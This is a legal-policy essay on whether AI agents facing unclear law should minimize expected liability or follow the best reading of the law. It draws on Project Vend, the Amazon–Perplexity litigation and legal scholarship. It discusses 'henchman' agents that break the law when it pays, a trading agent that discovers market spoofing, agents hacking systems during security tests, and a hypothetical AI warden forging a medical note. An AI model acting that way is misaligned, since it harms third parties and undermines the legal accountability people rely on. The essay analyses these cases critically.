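# Minimizing Legal Risk or Following the Best Reading of the Law: What AI Agents Should Aim At

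## What an AI agent must decide when the law is unclear

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders or signing contracts. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Most of what an agent does is plainly legal, but sometimes an action might not be, and the agent must decide whether to go ahead, stop or ask someone. Researchers in law and AI have not settled what standard it should apply to that decision.

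Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives a small example from a shop for the company's office staff, run by agents built on its Claude models. One agent, Claudius, dealt with customers, and another, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree to a large purchase of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference in cash. The shop would pay if the price had risen, and the engineer would pay if it had fallen. Neither agent flagged a problem. Then another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a federal law from 1958, bans contracts like this one, and Seymour Cash called it off.

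Anthropic tells this as a story about naive agents, and it is one, but the law is less clear than the employee made it sound. The statute, 7 U.S.C. § 13-1 (2024), prohibits contracts for the sale of onions for future delivery made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". A board of trade is, roughly, an organized exchange, and an office chat channel doesn't look much like one. It is also debatable whether a deal counts as a sale for future delivery when the shop never delivers any onions. The ban, or some other commodities rule, may still cover the deal. The section takes its definitions from a much longer statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, which a careful lawyer would want to read first. A better-informed agent would have remembered the Onion Futures Act without help, but would then have had to decide whether it applied, which is harder. A case is a gray area when competent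 lawyers could disagree about whether an action is lawful.

An agent should sometimes ask a lawyer, but a $260 onion contract won't cover an hour of legal advice, and people use agents largely to save time. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a report on a meeting of legal scholars and computer scientists in Cambridge, repeats the point that requiring agents to consult a lawyer on every legal question would make them dramatically less efficient. For most questions, including when to call a lawyer, the agent needs its own standard.

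### Who answers for what an agent does

Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong. A sanction is what the law imposes on whoever is liable, such as a fine, damages, a prison term, or an order to stop. Under the onion statute, the sanction is a misdemeanor conviction and a fine of up to $5,000.

An AI agent cannot currently be liable for anything, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore compare demanding that AIs obey the law, under current law, to demanding it of cows or rocks. The two legal scholars would like to give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. For now, a workable shortcut is to hold an agent to the rules that would apply if it were human. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research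 on designing AI systems around law. On their account, an agent that markets a product should avoid fraudulent claims whether or not the law of fraud binds the agent itself. Any sanction still falls on a person or company, which could be the user, the business that deployed the agent or the developer.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the fullest proposal for what agents should do about the law. It uses the term for both a design and a policy. As a design, a law-following AI is loyal to its principal within the limits of the law. It refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The second requirement matters more in cases like the onion deal, where nobody had ordered Seymour Cash to break the law. Earlier scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a handful of legal rules into code, whereas O'Keefe and his co-authors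 expect agents to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

They contrast this design with what they call an AI henchman, which is also loyal but obeys the law only when obedience serves the principal. A henchman may still obey often, like the drug smuggler in their example who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar figure earlier, the "bad man" who cares about law only for the material consequences it lets him predict. An observer often could not tell a henchman from a law-following agent. The two behave differently when an illegal act would benefit the principal and the principal would probably get away with it.

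As a policy, law-following AI means that the law should require AI agents in certain settings to be designed to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for this is strongest where agents exercise government power, partly because immunity doctrines often shield officials and the state from lawsuits. In one approach that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan sketch, Congress would fund government AI agents only if they follow the law, and the government would have to prove that they do in a specified evaluation before deploying them. The two are far less sure about requiring this of agents that act for private principals, since ordinary lawsuits and law enforcement already address some of the lawbreaking there.

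None of this resolves the question about the onions. An agent can follow an instruction to refuse illegal actions only if it can tell which actions are illegal.

### Unclear text, unclear facts and unenforced law

"It isn't clear whether we can do this" covers at least three different predicaments, and an agent that mixes them up will go wrong.

The words of the law may be unclear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, punishes whoever intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity's users sent the assistant there anyway, and in November 2025 Amazon sued. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots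 to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, while only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. It is therefore unclear whether the user or Perplexity is accessing Amazon's computers.

In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that kept the assistant off the site while the case went on. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, vacated the order. The judges reasoned that "whoever" in the statute means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so it is the user who accesses the site. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that they left that ruling in place in September.

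A court considering a preliminary injunction asks, among other things, whether the plaintiff is likely to win. An agent has to make a similar estimate before it acts, and in this case two courts considering the same software and the same statute reached opposite conclusions. Serious lawyers also disagreed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's reading. The question is still only partly settled. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray warn that a design in which the developer's servers contacted Amazon directly might fare differently. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service as a contract.

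Sometimes the law is clear but the facts are not. An employee told Claudius that several people had been taking items from the shop's fridge without paying. Shoplifting is clearly illegal, but Claudius did not know who the thieves were, and its first plan was to message them and demand payment. Demanding money from someone who owes it is ordinary business, but accusing a person who had paid of theft and demanding money from them could itself be a legal wrong. Claudius might have learned who had paid from sales records, but not from more legal research.

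The law and the facts may also both be clear, but enforcement unlikely. Claudius next tried to hire the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer, at $10 an hour. That is well below California's minimum wage, so the legal question was not a close one. But an Anthropic employee would be unlikely to file a wage claim over a few hours of watching a fridge. The low chance of a claim doesn't make the offer acceptable, though an agent may be tempted to reason that way.

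### Two probabilities

It helps to distinguish the merits probability from the enforcement probability. The merits probability is the chance that a competent, honest court with the facts before it would hold an action unlawful. The enforcement probability is the chance that someone detects the action and brings a claim or charge over it.

The merits probability reflects doubts about both the text and the facts. Factual doubts count because the agent, unlike the imagined court, doesn't have the facts and must allow for different possibilities. Lax enforcement doesn't affect the merits probability. For the $10 wage, the merits probability is close to one and the enforcement probability is close to zero. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is nearly the reverse, since the merits were contested but a company that has already sent a warning is quite likely to sue. The onion contract is probably somewhere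 in the middle on the merits and very low on enforcement, because few prosecutors would bring a misdemeanor case over $260 of onions.

Multiplying the chance that an action is unlawful by the chance that it draws a charge hides the difference between them. Suppose only a $5,000 fine is at stake. If an action is 90 percent likely to be unlawful and has a 2 percent chance of drawing a charge, the expected fine is 0.9 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $90. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same expected fine. But the principal in the first case is almost certainly breaking the law and almost certainly won't be charged, while the principal in the second has almost certainly done nothing unlawful and should expect to be charged.

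The probability that an act is illegal and the probability of enforcement are not independent, since prosecutors and plaintiffs prefer cases they can win. But enforcement also responds to factors unrelated to legality. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests, and people began asking why nobody had charged the two developers with hacking. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) relays a suggestion from the news site TechCrunch that the Justice Department might have been more willing to bring a case against a Chinese developer. If that is right, the probability of enforcement depends on the defendant's nationality, even though the statute is the same for everyone. Techdirt also notes that after the Perplexity ruling a person, rather than the tool, does the "accessing" under the hacking statute, but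 it can be hard to work out which person, which matters to any principal.

### Three standards

Three candidate rules for an agent facing a gray area differ mainly in what they do with these two numbers.

1. Liability minimization: choose the action with the lowest expected liability, which is the merits probability times the enforcement probability times the sanction, plus the expected costs of a legal defense.
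2. Best-reading compliance: act only as the most plausible reading of the law allows, whatever the enforcement probability.
3. A good-faith standard: act only on a sincerely held legal position that has a required degree of support and that a proper process produced.

The first rule, minimizing legal risk, is the only one that takes into account the chance of getting caught. Its pure form leaves out what the principal stands to gain, while its net form weighs that gain against the liability. Under best-reading compliance, the agent treats legal rules as standards for its own conduct, an attitude that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. The good-faith standard is modeled on rules that American lawyers and tax advisers already work under. Depending on how much legal support it requires, it can permit an action that the agent thinks will probably turn out to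 be unlawful.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent should minimize legal risk or follow the best reading of the law. Their article ends with a research agenda, and its fourth question is how a law-following AI should decide whether an action it is considering would probably violate the law. They want a way to tell whether the agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law or "merely offering a defense or rationalization".

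That distinction is hard to observe, because the two can produce the same answer. Suppose Seymour Cash had responded to the objection about onion futures by saying that an office chat channel is not a board of trade. It might have reached that position by reading the definitions or by searching for any argument that would save the sale, and a reader could not tell which from the answer. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's troubles came from the models' training to be helpful, and a habit of pleasing customers would tend to bias a model toward concluding that the law allows what they want.

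O'Keefe and colleagues worry that even a sincere agent, relying on its own judgment, might reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing, though far from problem-free, to have the agent predict how a court would decide. In some cases the law may be indeterminate, so that even a perfect reader would find no right answer.

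The seventh question on the agenda is how strictly an agent should follow the law, that is, when it should be able to take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. The agenda's answer is "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. It treats refraining from murder as much more important than refraining from jaywalking, and suggests that obeying literally every law would be too great a burden. It also notes that it is often hard to predict how a law will apply to particular facts, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. The Perplexity case is a fairly good example of this last point, because the Ninth Circuit would have had nothing to decide if the company had treated Amazon's warning as final.

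The Cambridge workshop considered the same question in terms of enforcement. Lawmakers write some rules on the assumption that officials will apply them selectively, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. One example in the Lawfare proceedings is European data protection law, where replacing selective enforcement with automated monitoring of the whole internet could give rarely enforced rules a force that legislators never intended. Millions of agents that followed the law to the letter could have a similar effect. This is a reason to let agents run some legal risk under at least some laws, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much risk and under which laws.

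## The case for minimizing expected liability

The idea behind liability minimization dates back at least to 1897, when Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, published "The Path of the Law" to clear up what he saw as a common confusion between law and morality. He described a "bad man" who cares nothing for his neighbors' ethical rules but cares a good deal about keeping his money and staying out of jail, so he wants to know what the courts will do to him. Holmes thought that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it the same way.

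Holmes wasn't advising people to live like the bad man, and Lemley and Casey (2019) note in *Remedies for Robots* that he understood how much moral concerns affect everyday decisions. Readers also disagree about how bad the bad man is. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes him from a "very bad man" who breaks a contract, refuses to pay for the breach and obstructs every attempt to collect. The difference matters for AI agents because one that treats a sanction as a price, and lets its principal pay it, does much less damage than one that also works to keep the sanction from being imposed. O'Keefe and colleagues think that their AI henchman is closer to the very bad man on Luban's reading.

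The economist Gary Becker formalized this outlook in 1968. He argued that people commit a crime when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, which is the size of the sanction times the chance of suffering it. Criminals, on this account, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Critics replied that real offenders have poor information and don't weigh costs and benefits so carefully. Hegel had earlier objected on moral grounds that punishing people purely to deter them treats them like dogs threatened with a stick. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, answer that neither objection applies to a machine, since designers can build it to optimize and it has no moral rights to violate. They therefore consider Becker's theory a fairly good specification for software, even though it describes people poorly.

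### What legal scholars have said about machines

The scholars who applied the idea of the bad man to robotics disagree about how to use it. Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017) is mostly a forecast that profit-maximizing firms will build machines that minimize liability, whatever philosophers decide. Philosophers were then debating which ethical theory engineers should build into self-driving cars, and Casey thought they had overlooked the legal system.

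Casey's main example is a car that comes upon five teenagers who have run into the road after a ball. The car can hit them, or it can swerve and overturn, injuring its passenger. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must pay for every injury regardless of fault. Paying one victim is cheaper than paying five, so a car that minimizes liability would swerve. Now suppose that the manufacturer owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident. It would then have to pay only for injuring the passenger, so the car would hit the teenagers. The car's choice changes with the liability rule, although the two situations are morally identical.

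Casey finds this less gloomy than it sounds, because voters who dislike what the car does can change the liability rule, and the manufacturer will then change the car. This is a reason to think that liability-minimizing machines are predictable and that a democracy can steer them, but it gives little reason to think they behave well under current law.

Lemley and Casey start from the law of remedies, which deals with what a plaintiff gets after winning. They distinguish a normative view of law, on which a red light forbids drivers to cross, from an economic view, on which it attaches a small chance of a modest fine to crossing. People can get through life without choosing between these views, but programmers have to either write a flat rule against entering the intersection or give doing so a negative weight, which the machine balances against other goals. (An infinite negative weight works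 like a flat rule.) They expect programmers to use weights in the vast majority of applications because flat rules handle exceptions badly. For example, a car that can never run a red light will stay where it is even when a truck is about to hit it.

That argument is weaker now, because it assumed that programmers would have to list every exception in advance, and a modern agent can read a traffic code, including its exceptions, in English. Lemley and Casey also think some legal remedies aim to stop conduct altogether rather than put a price on it, as when a thief has to return a car or an infringer has to hand over the profits from a stolen trade secret.

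Nerantzi and Sartor come closest to proposing that agents minimize expected liability. They worry about crimes that no human intended. For example, someone tells a trading agent to maximize profit, and the agent works out for itself that it can make money by spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price and planning to cancel them. The owner had no criminal intent, and blaming the software is pointless. They suggest a separate system of sanctions, outside ordinary criminal law, which the agent would count against an action when deciding whether to take it. They call the purely self-interested version of such an agent *machina economicissima*.

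But they don't insist that every agent work this way. They would require deployers to install some compliance mechanism, and an agent that treats legal rules as overriding constraints would also satisfy the requirement. So would a hybrid that absolutely forbids homicide and heavily penalizes lesser violations. They mainly argue that lawmakers should set sanctions with the self-interested machine in mind, since some machines will be like that, just as lawmakers have to account for bad men when they write laws for humans. A similar project at the Max Planck Institute would have people build an "AI deterrence formula" into their agents, and would punish only the humans who leave it out or delegate carelessly.

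### The formula

For a single action, the calculation is:

expected liability = merits probability × enforcement probability × sanction + expected defense costs

The merits probability assumes a competent, honest court, but a thoroughgoing bad man would rather use his odds with the judge he will actually get. Multiplying the merits probability by the enforcement probability estimates the chance of losing a case. This estimate will usually be somewhat too low, because strong cases attract more enforcement than weak ones.

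The sanction includes everything the law may impose, expressed in a common unit. Fines and damages are already in dollars, but a prison term or an order to shut down a product has to be converted. Lemley and Casey point out that many machines are designed to optimize something other than money. A surgical robot might maximize successful operations, and a parole algorithm might minimize reoffending, so someone has to translate legal sanctions into those terms.

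Unlike the rest of the formula, defense costs hardly depend on the merits, because lawyers generally charge whether or not the client wins. The expected defense cost is roughly the probability of enforcement times the legal bill. Suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of being unlawful and a 50 percent chance of drawing a lawsuit, with potential damages of $100,000 and a legal bill of $50,000. The expected damages are $5,000 and the expected defense costs are $25,000, so five-sixths of the expected liability comes from the risk of having to defend an action that is probably lawful. An agent that minimizes expected liability will therefore tend to give way to anyone who sues readily, such as a large company with a legal department.

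How badly this distorts the agent's behavior depends on which form of the standard it follows. Under the pure form, the agent ignores the principal's gains, so it will often do nothing if that is an option. Under the net form, it picks the option with the largest expected gain after subtracting expected liability. This lets it take sensible risks, but it will also knowingly break the law when doing so yields the largest net gain. Economists usually have something like the net form in mind. Casey cites the legal scholar Margo Schlanger for the term "liability minimization", and Schlanger adds that firms weigh liability against the cost of preventing accidents.

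Nerantzi and Sartor illustrate the net form with a trading agent. Trading honestly earns 2 units. Manipulating the market earns 10, with a 20 percent chance of being detected and losing 2 in reputation. Manipulation is therefore worth 9.6 on average, so the agent manipulates. If manipulators who are caught also face a sanction of 100, the expected value of manipulation falls to 0.2 × (10 − 2 − 100) + 0.8 × 10, or −10.4, and the agent trades honestly.

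Everyone agrees that the conduct in this example is illegal, but the example extends to a gray area where a court might or might not classify the trade as manipulation. Detection then leads to the sanction only if the court finds manipulation, and the merits probability is the chance that it does. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the trade beats honest trading whenever the merits probability is below 38 percent, which looks reasonably cautious. But if the chance of detection falls to 10 percent and the law stays the same, the cutoff rises to 78 percent, and the agent will make a trade even when it believes the trade is probably a crime.

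### Whose liability counts

The formula can't be applied until someone specifies whose liability to count. Casey counts the manufacturer's. Nerantzi and Sartor give their agent a utility function that reflects only the user's interests. The AI henchman protects its principal, who could be a user or a business that deploys the agent to deal with customers. These choices can lead an agent to act in opposite ways.

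An agent that "minimizes legal risk" may act differently depending on whose risk it minimizes, so a user might reasonably want to know whose it is. For example, after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant, any liability under the federal hacking statute would tend to fall on the user. The assistant would therefore have one more reason to stay away from Amazon if it minimized the user's liability, but one less if it minimized Perplexity's.

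Having the agent minimize everyone's combined liability is the obvious compromise, and it removes the incentive to shift costs onto anyone left out of the total. But the agent then has to predict how courts will divide responsibility, and Lemley and Casey expect long fights over that among designers, data suppliers, owners and users. A company that wrongly expects someone else to pay will program its machine with too low an estimate of liability. The total also leaves out harm to people who are unlikely to sue because they don't know what happened to them or can't afford a lawyer.

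When an AI agent works for the government, expected liability may be close to zero whatever the agent does. A human official who violates someone's rights can be personally prosecuted or sued. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this risk doesn't deter an AI henchman, which considers only the risk to its boss, and immunity and indemnification will often protect the boss. Minimizing expected liability would therefore give the agent almost no reason to respect constitutional rights. Even someone who supports liability minimization in commerce should probably not want it in government.

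### Why someone might still want it

For a private business, minimizing expected liability has several advantages. Because expected liability is a number, the agent can compare options on a single scale, pass anything above a threshold to a human, and record its estimates so that the deployer can later check them against actual claims. Insurers already price legal risk, and so do companies deciding whether to settle a lawsuit. "Follow the law" is harder to audit, because two competent auditors may disagree about what the law requires.

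The standard also avoids arguments about interpretation. Lawyers disagree about whether a statute's ordinary meaning should prevail over its purpose, and about how much weight to give to what legislators said when they passed it. A liability minimizer doesn't have to take a side. In the Perplexity case, it would need to know only how likely a judge in that circuit was to agree with Amazon, not what "access" really means. Predicting rulings isn't easy (the district court and the appeals court disagreed), but it is a familiar kind of problem, and an agent can learn from its mistakes when courts rule.

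Deployers are also likely to accept agents that minimize expected liability. A business that already weighs legal risk against profit will want an agent that does the same, and Casey expects the incentive to build such agents to grow as they become feasible. If one vendor's agent follows a stricter standard and declines profitable actions that carry little risk of a claim, customers may switch to another vendor's, unless a regulator holds every vendor to that standard.

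Casey also argues that lawmakers can change how a liability minimizer behaves by changing a sanction or a liability rule, without having to understand how the agent works or retrain it. Nerantzi and Sartor add that a single mechanism can handle both criminal and civil law. Criminal sanctions should exceed whatever the offender gains, because the aim is to stop the conduct. Much of civil law aims only to make people pay for the harm they cause, and leaves them free to go ahead if the activity is worth more than the payment.

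Contracts show why this flexibility can be useful. Suppose a shop has promised 100 jackets to one customer for $50 each, and a second buyer offers $80. The shop would earn an extra $3,000 by selling to the second buyer. If the first customer can buy similar jackets elsewhere for $65, the shop would owe $1,500 in compensation. The shop and the second buyer come out ahead, and the first customer is no worse off. This is known as efficient breach, and American contract law generally tolerates it. An agent that counted damages as a cost would accept the second buyer's offer, while one that treated every promise as a command would refuse it.

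Nerantzi and Sartor also suggest that the calculation could stand in, imperfectly, for defenses such as necessity, which excuses someone who breaks a rule to prevent something worse. If the benefit outweighs even a heavy penalty, the act may have been justified. For example, a driver who runs a red light to escape a truck gains far more than the ticket costs. But their agent counts only benefits to its user, so it would give no weight to saving a stranger's life and would treat a large enough illegal profit the same way as an emergency.

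Expected liability is also hard to calculate. To price an injury, the machine must predict how a jury will value it, and Lemley and Casey doubt that anyone can do this well. They cite a textbook in which estimates of the value of a human life range, worldwide, from $70,000 to $16.3 million. They also say that juries tend to punish companies for writing down the calculations that economists recommend, because a deliberate decision to accept someone's injury seems worse than carelessness. A liability-minimizing agent routinely records such calculations, and a plaintiff's lawyer can ask for the logs. The audit trail that makes the standard attractive to a deployer could therefore increase the sanction.

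### Too much caution and too little

Legal uncertainty can make a liability minimizer either more or less cautious, as Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Uncertainty gives people who take too little care some chance of escaping liability, which weakens their incentive to take care. It also means that taking a bit more care lowers the chance that a court will find against them, which strengthens the incentive. The net effect depends largely on how uncertain the standard is.

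Suppose an agent runs an advertising campaign and can spend money on checking whether its claims are accurate. The law requires "reasonable" checking. For simplicity, assume that every customer harmed by a false claim sues, that damages equal the harm, and that lawyers are free. In the "fairly clear" case, nearly everyone agrees that $1,000 of checking is too little and $3,000 is enough. In the "very unclear" case, courts are so unpredictable that the amount of checking hardly affects how they rule.

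| Spending on checks | Expected harm to customers | Spending plus harm | Chance of liability, fairly clear standard | Agent's total cost, fairly clear standard | Chance of liability, very unclear standard | Agent's total cost, very unclear standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 100% | $6,000 | 60% | $3,600 |
| $1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | 95% | $4,800 | 55% | $3,200 |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 | 50% | $3,250 | 50% | $3,250 |
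| $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | 5% | $3,100 | 45% | $3,900 |
| $4,000 | $1,800 | $5,800 | 0% | $4,000 | 40% | $4,720 |

Spending $2,000 on checking is best for everyone together, because spending plus harm is lowest there. An agent following the net form spends $3,000 under the fairly clear standard, because the extra $1,000 nearly eliminates the risk of liability. Under the very unclear standard it spends only $1,000, because more checking barely reduces that risk. An agent following the pure form ignores the cost of checking, so in both cases it either spends $4,000 or cancels the campaign.

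So a net-form agent will be too careful near a legal boundary that is slightly unclear and too careless where the law is very unclear, as it often is for new technology. Lawmakers can therefore also change the agent's behavior by clarifying a rule, even if they don't change the sanction.

There is good evidence that people are too cautious when they fear lawsuits. Critics use the term defensive medicine for doctors ordering tests mainly to protect themselves. It is hard to measure because nearly every doctor can be sued, but Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found an exception in the American military. During the period they studied, active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their family members could, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Some bases also closed their hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care for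 reasons unrelated to their health. Comparing these groups, they found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits cut inpatient spending by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

Five percent is modest, but doctors care about more than avoiding lawsuits, including their patients. An agent following the pure form would have nothing to weigh against liability, so it would probably be overcautious by much more. An agent following the net form would do better, but it would sometimes choose to break the law.

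### Raising the sanction when few people get caught

The net form permits much lawbreaking wherever enforcement is weak. Becker would raise the sanction as the chance of getting caught falls, so that the expected sanction still equals the harm. This requires a sanction equal to the harm divided by the chance of getting caught. If 1 percent of violators get caught, each of those caught should pay 100 times the harm.

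Lemley and Casey think large but rarely imposed penalties might suit machines better than people. A 10 percent chance of ten years in prison may deter as well as a certain one-year sentence, but it seems unfair to the few who serve the ten years. They argue that fairness among robots isn't a concern, and that robots can multiply the penalty by its probability. But an AI agent has no money and can't serve a sentence, so a person or company bears the penalty. Whoever pays 100 times the harm can still object that this is unfair, particularly if hundreds of others did the same thing and paid nothing.

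Many defendants also can't pay. Suppose an action causes $10,000 of harm and has a 1 percent chance of enforcement, so the right sanction is $1 million. A small business with $200,000 can lose only that much, so its expected sanction is $2,000, a fifth of the harm. Raising the penalty to $10 million would not change that. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Lemley and Casey expect AI systems to become increasingly judgment-proof as they get easier to make, and suggest looking past the owner to the manufacturer. A large developer could pay, but it would then face multiplied penalties for the acts of millions of users it can't see, and it might respond by making its agents refuse anything even slightly doubtful.

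Whether a sanction deters Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent depends heavily on the chance of detection. A sanction of 100 is enough when that chance is 20 percent but, with the other numbers unchanged, not when it falls below about 8 percent. At 1 percent, the sanction would have to be nearly 800. Nerantzi and Sartor don't want sanctions to rise without limit, because enforcers sometimes blame the wrong party and extreme penalties would also deter the rare violation that is justified.

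Large penalties can also lower the odds of enforcement. Lemley and Casey quote the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who warn that high sanctions may make juries less willing to convict and lead wrongdoers to try harder to avoid detection. Either response would require a still higher sanction. Whoever sets the penalty must also estimate how many violations go undetected, which is especially difficult for a new technology.

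The multiplier is still useful when victims discover a violation half or a third of the time, because doubling or tripling damages is feasible and most businesses could pay. It mostly fails when the probability of enforcement is 1 percent, and that is the sort of case where a net-form agent most needs deterring.

### Kolt's doubts about sanctions for agents

So far the sanctions have fallen on people and companies. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers sanctioning AI agents directly, for example by disabling them or confiscating assets they control, and raises three doubts about doing so. Kolt identifies work by Casey, by Lemley and Casey, and by Nerantzi and Sartor as more optimistic. That work predates Kolt's paper but suggests some replies.

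Kolt's first doubt is that developers and users may not want to build agents that respond to sanctions, since such agents will pass up profitable opportunities. Casey would answer that a firm that has to pay for its agent's violations will want the agent to take them into account. Where the firm doesn't have to pay, Nerantzi and Sartor would impose a legal duty to install a compliance mechanism. That seems right, but an inspector must be able to tell whether the mechanism is installed and working. This is easier for a trading program with an explicit utility function than for a language model told to consider legal risk.

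The second doubt is about agents so capable that nobody can disable or destroy them. Nerantzi and Sartor can reply that the agent counts their sanction against an action before taking it, so the sanction doesn't depend on anyone being able to shut the agent down. I find this unpersuasive for the agents Kolt has in mind. If nobody can stop the agent or collect from anyone responsible for it, the probability of enforcement is zero, and a competent agent will use zero when it calculates expected liability. Designers could tell the agent to count the full sanction anyway, but then it would no longer be minimizing expected liability.

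Kolt also doubts that threats will deter AI agents even if someone can carry them out, because their motivations may be very different from those of people or corporations. Lemley and Casey largely concede this, writing that no legal sanction will deter a robot whose programming makes it indifferent to money. Nerantzi and Sartor avoid the problem by assuming an agent that wants to increase its income and reduce its losses, but they acknowledged in 2024 that agents of the kind they describe were still rare. Developers of language-model agents shape behavior mainly through training and instructions, so they have to test whether a particular agent responds to a threatened sanction.

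Kolt prefers agents that take Hart's internal point of view, but admits that building them would be very difficult. One reason for this preference is a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, including some that humans would never understand or even notice. Kolt thinks an approach based on sanctions will surely fail in this scenario. Casey's voters can change a liability rule when they dislike what a machine does, but only if they know what it is doing.

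## The case for following the most plausible reading of the law

Holmes's bad man uses the law to predict what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart noticed that most people in a working legal system also take an internal point of view, treating legal rules, in a phrase that Kolt quotes, "as standards for the appraisal of their own and others' behaviour". Suppose a bookkeeper finds that her company underpaid its sales tax by $300, and that no audit will ever catch the mistake. A bad man would leave it alone, but someone with the internal point of view would pay because the company owes the money, and would think a little less of a competitor who didn't.

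The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, whose account O'Keefe and colleagues rely on, describes the attitude as practical acceptance of a rule, meaning a readiness to guide and judge conduct by it. The bookkeeper can think the sales tax is unjust and still have this attitude, as long as she regards the law as "obligation-imposing", in Shapiro's term, and not merely as a source of threats.

This makes the idea easier to apply to software, because designers don't have to convince an agent that every statute is wise. They may not even have to settle whether it has attitudes. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that people dispute whether an AI system can truly take the internal point of view, but they think designers can build one that acts as if it did. They add that every society has some bad men, but nobody has to deploy an AI agent that acts like one.

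Their case is most persuasive for agents that work for the government. They imagine a state prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight. A vindictive warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but not an AI agent acting as warden, because it isn't a person under the civil rights statute. He also couldn't sue the medical staff, because the agent deceived them, or the state, because it is immune in this example. An agent that minimized liability would therefore have no reason to avoid forging the note, but an agent that followed the law would clearly have to refuse, because the Supreme Court held decades ago that officials may not deliberately interfere with prescribed treatment.

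Kolt hopes for two benefits from agents that act as if they held the internal point of view. They would obey the law even when nobody could punish them, which is nearly true by definition. They might also respect a law's purpose and not just its wording, which is much less certain. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if officials could trust agents to obey the law, they would spend less on policing them and have fewer reasons to search through users' private affairs.

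But someone who wants to obey the law still has to work out what it requires.

### Government lawyers and the best view

The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the US Justice Department, advises the president and federal agencies on whether their proposed actions are lawful, and its advice is controlling within the executive branch. In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), David Barron, then the office's acting head, wrote that its lawyers must give their "best understanding of what the law requires", and "not simply an advocate's defense" of what the administration proposes. His reason was that the office often handles new questions that courts are unlikely to resolve, so its answer may be final. AI agents will often be in the same position, because people rarely litigate over small sums, such as $260 of onions.

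Much of the memo describes procedures, some of which an agent could copy. The office asks the agency that wants an opinion for its own legal analysis. If two agencies disagree, it hears from both. It gives great weight to its past opinions. A second senior lawyer reviews each draft, and if there isn't time for a thorough review, the office has to say so in its advice. When the office concludes that a proposal would be unlawful, it tries to suggest a lawful alternative. This last practice might be the most useful one for a commercial agent, since its principal usually wants a result and doesn't much care about the method.

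Critics doubt that the office has lived up to this standard. According to *The Office of Legal Counsel*, an article in the Albany Government Law Review, Arthur Garrison argues that after September 11, 2001 the office stopped explaining the best view of the law and began advising the president as a private lawyer would. Sonia Mittal, also discussed in the article, argues that the leak and withdrawal of the office's opinions on torture showed how poorly the office resists political pressure.

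A newer dispute concerns the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed after Watergate to preserve presidents' papers. In spring 2026 the office concluded that the act is unconstitutional and that Donald Trump need not hand over his records, according to Good Morning America's *DOJ, rejecting decades-old law, says Trump can keep his presidential records* (2026). On May 20 federal judge John Bates found the act "likely constitutional" and ordered most of the president's staff to comply, as reported in The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). Courts have struck down some of the other contested actions the office approved, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump's Power Grabs* (2026).

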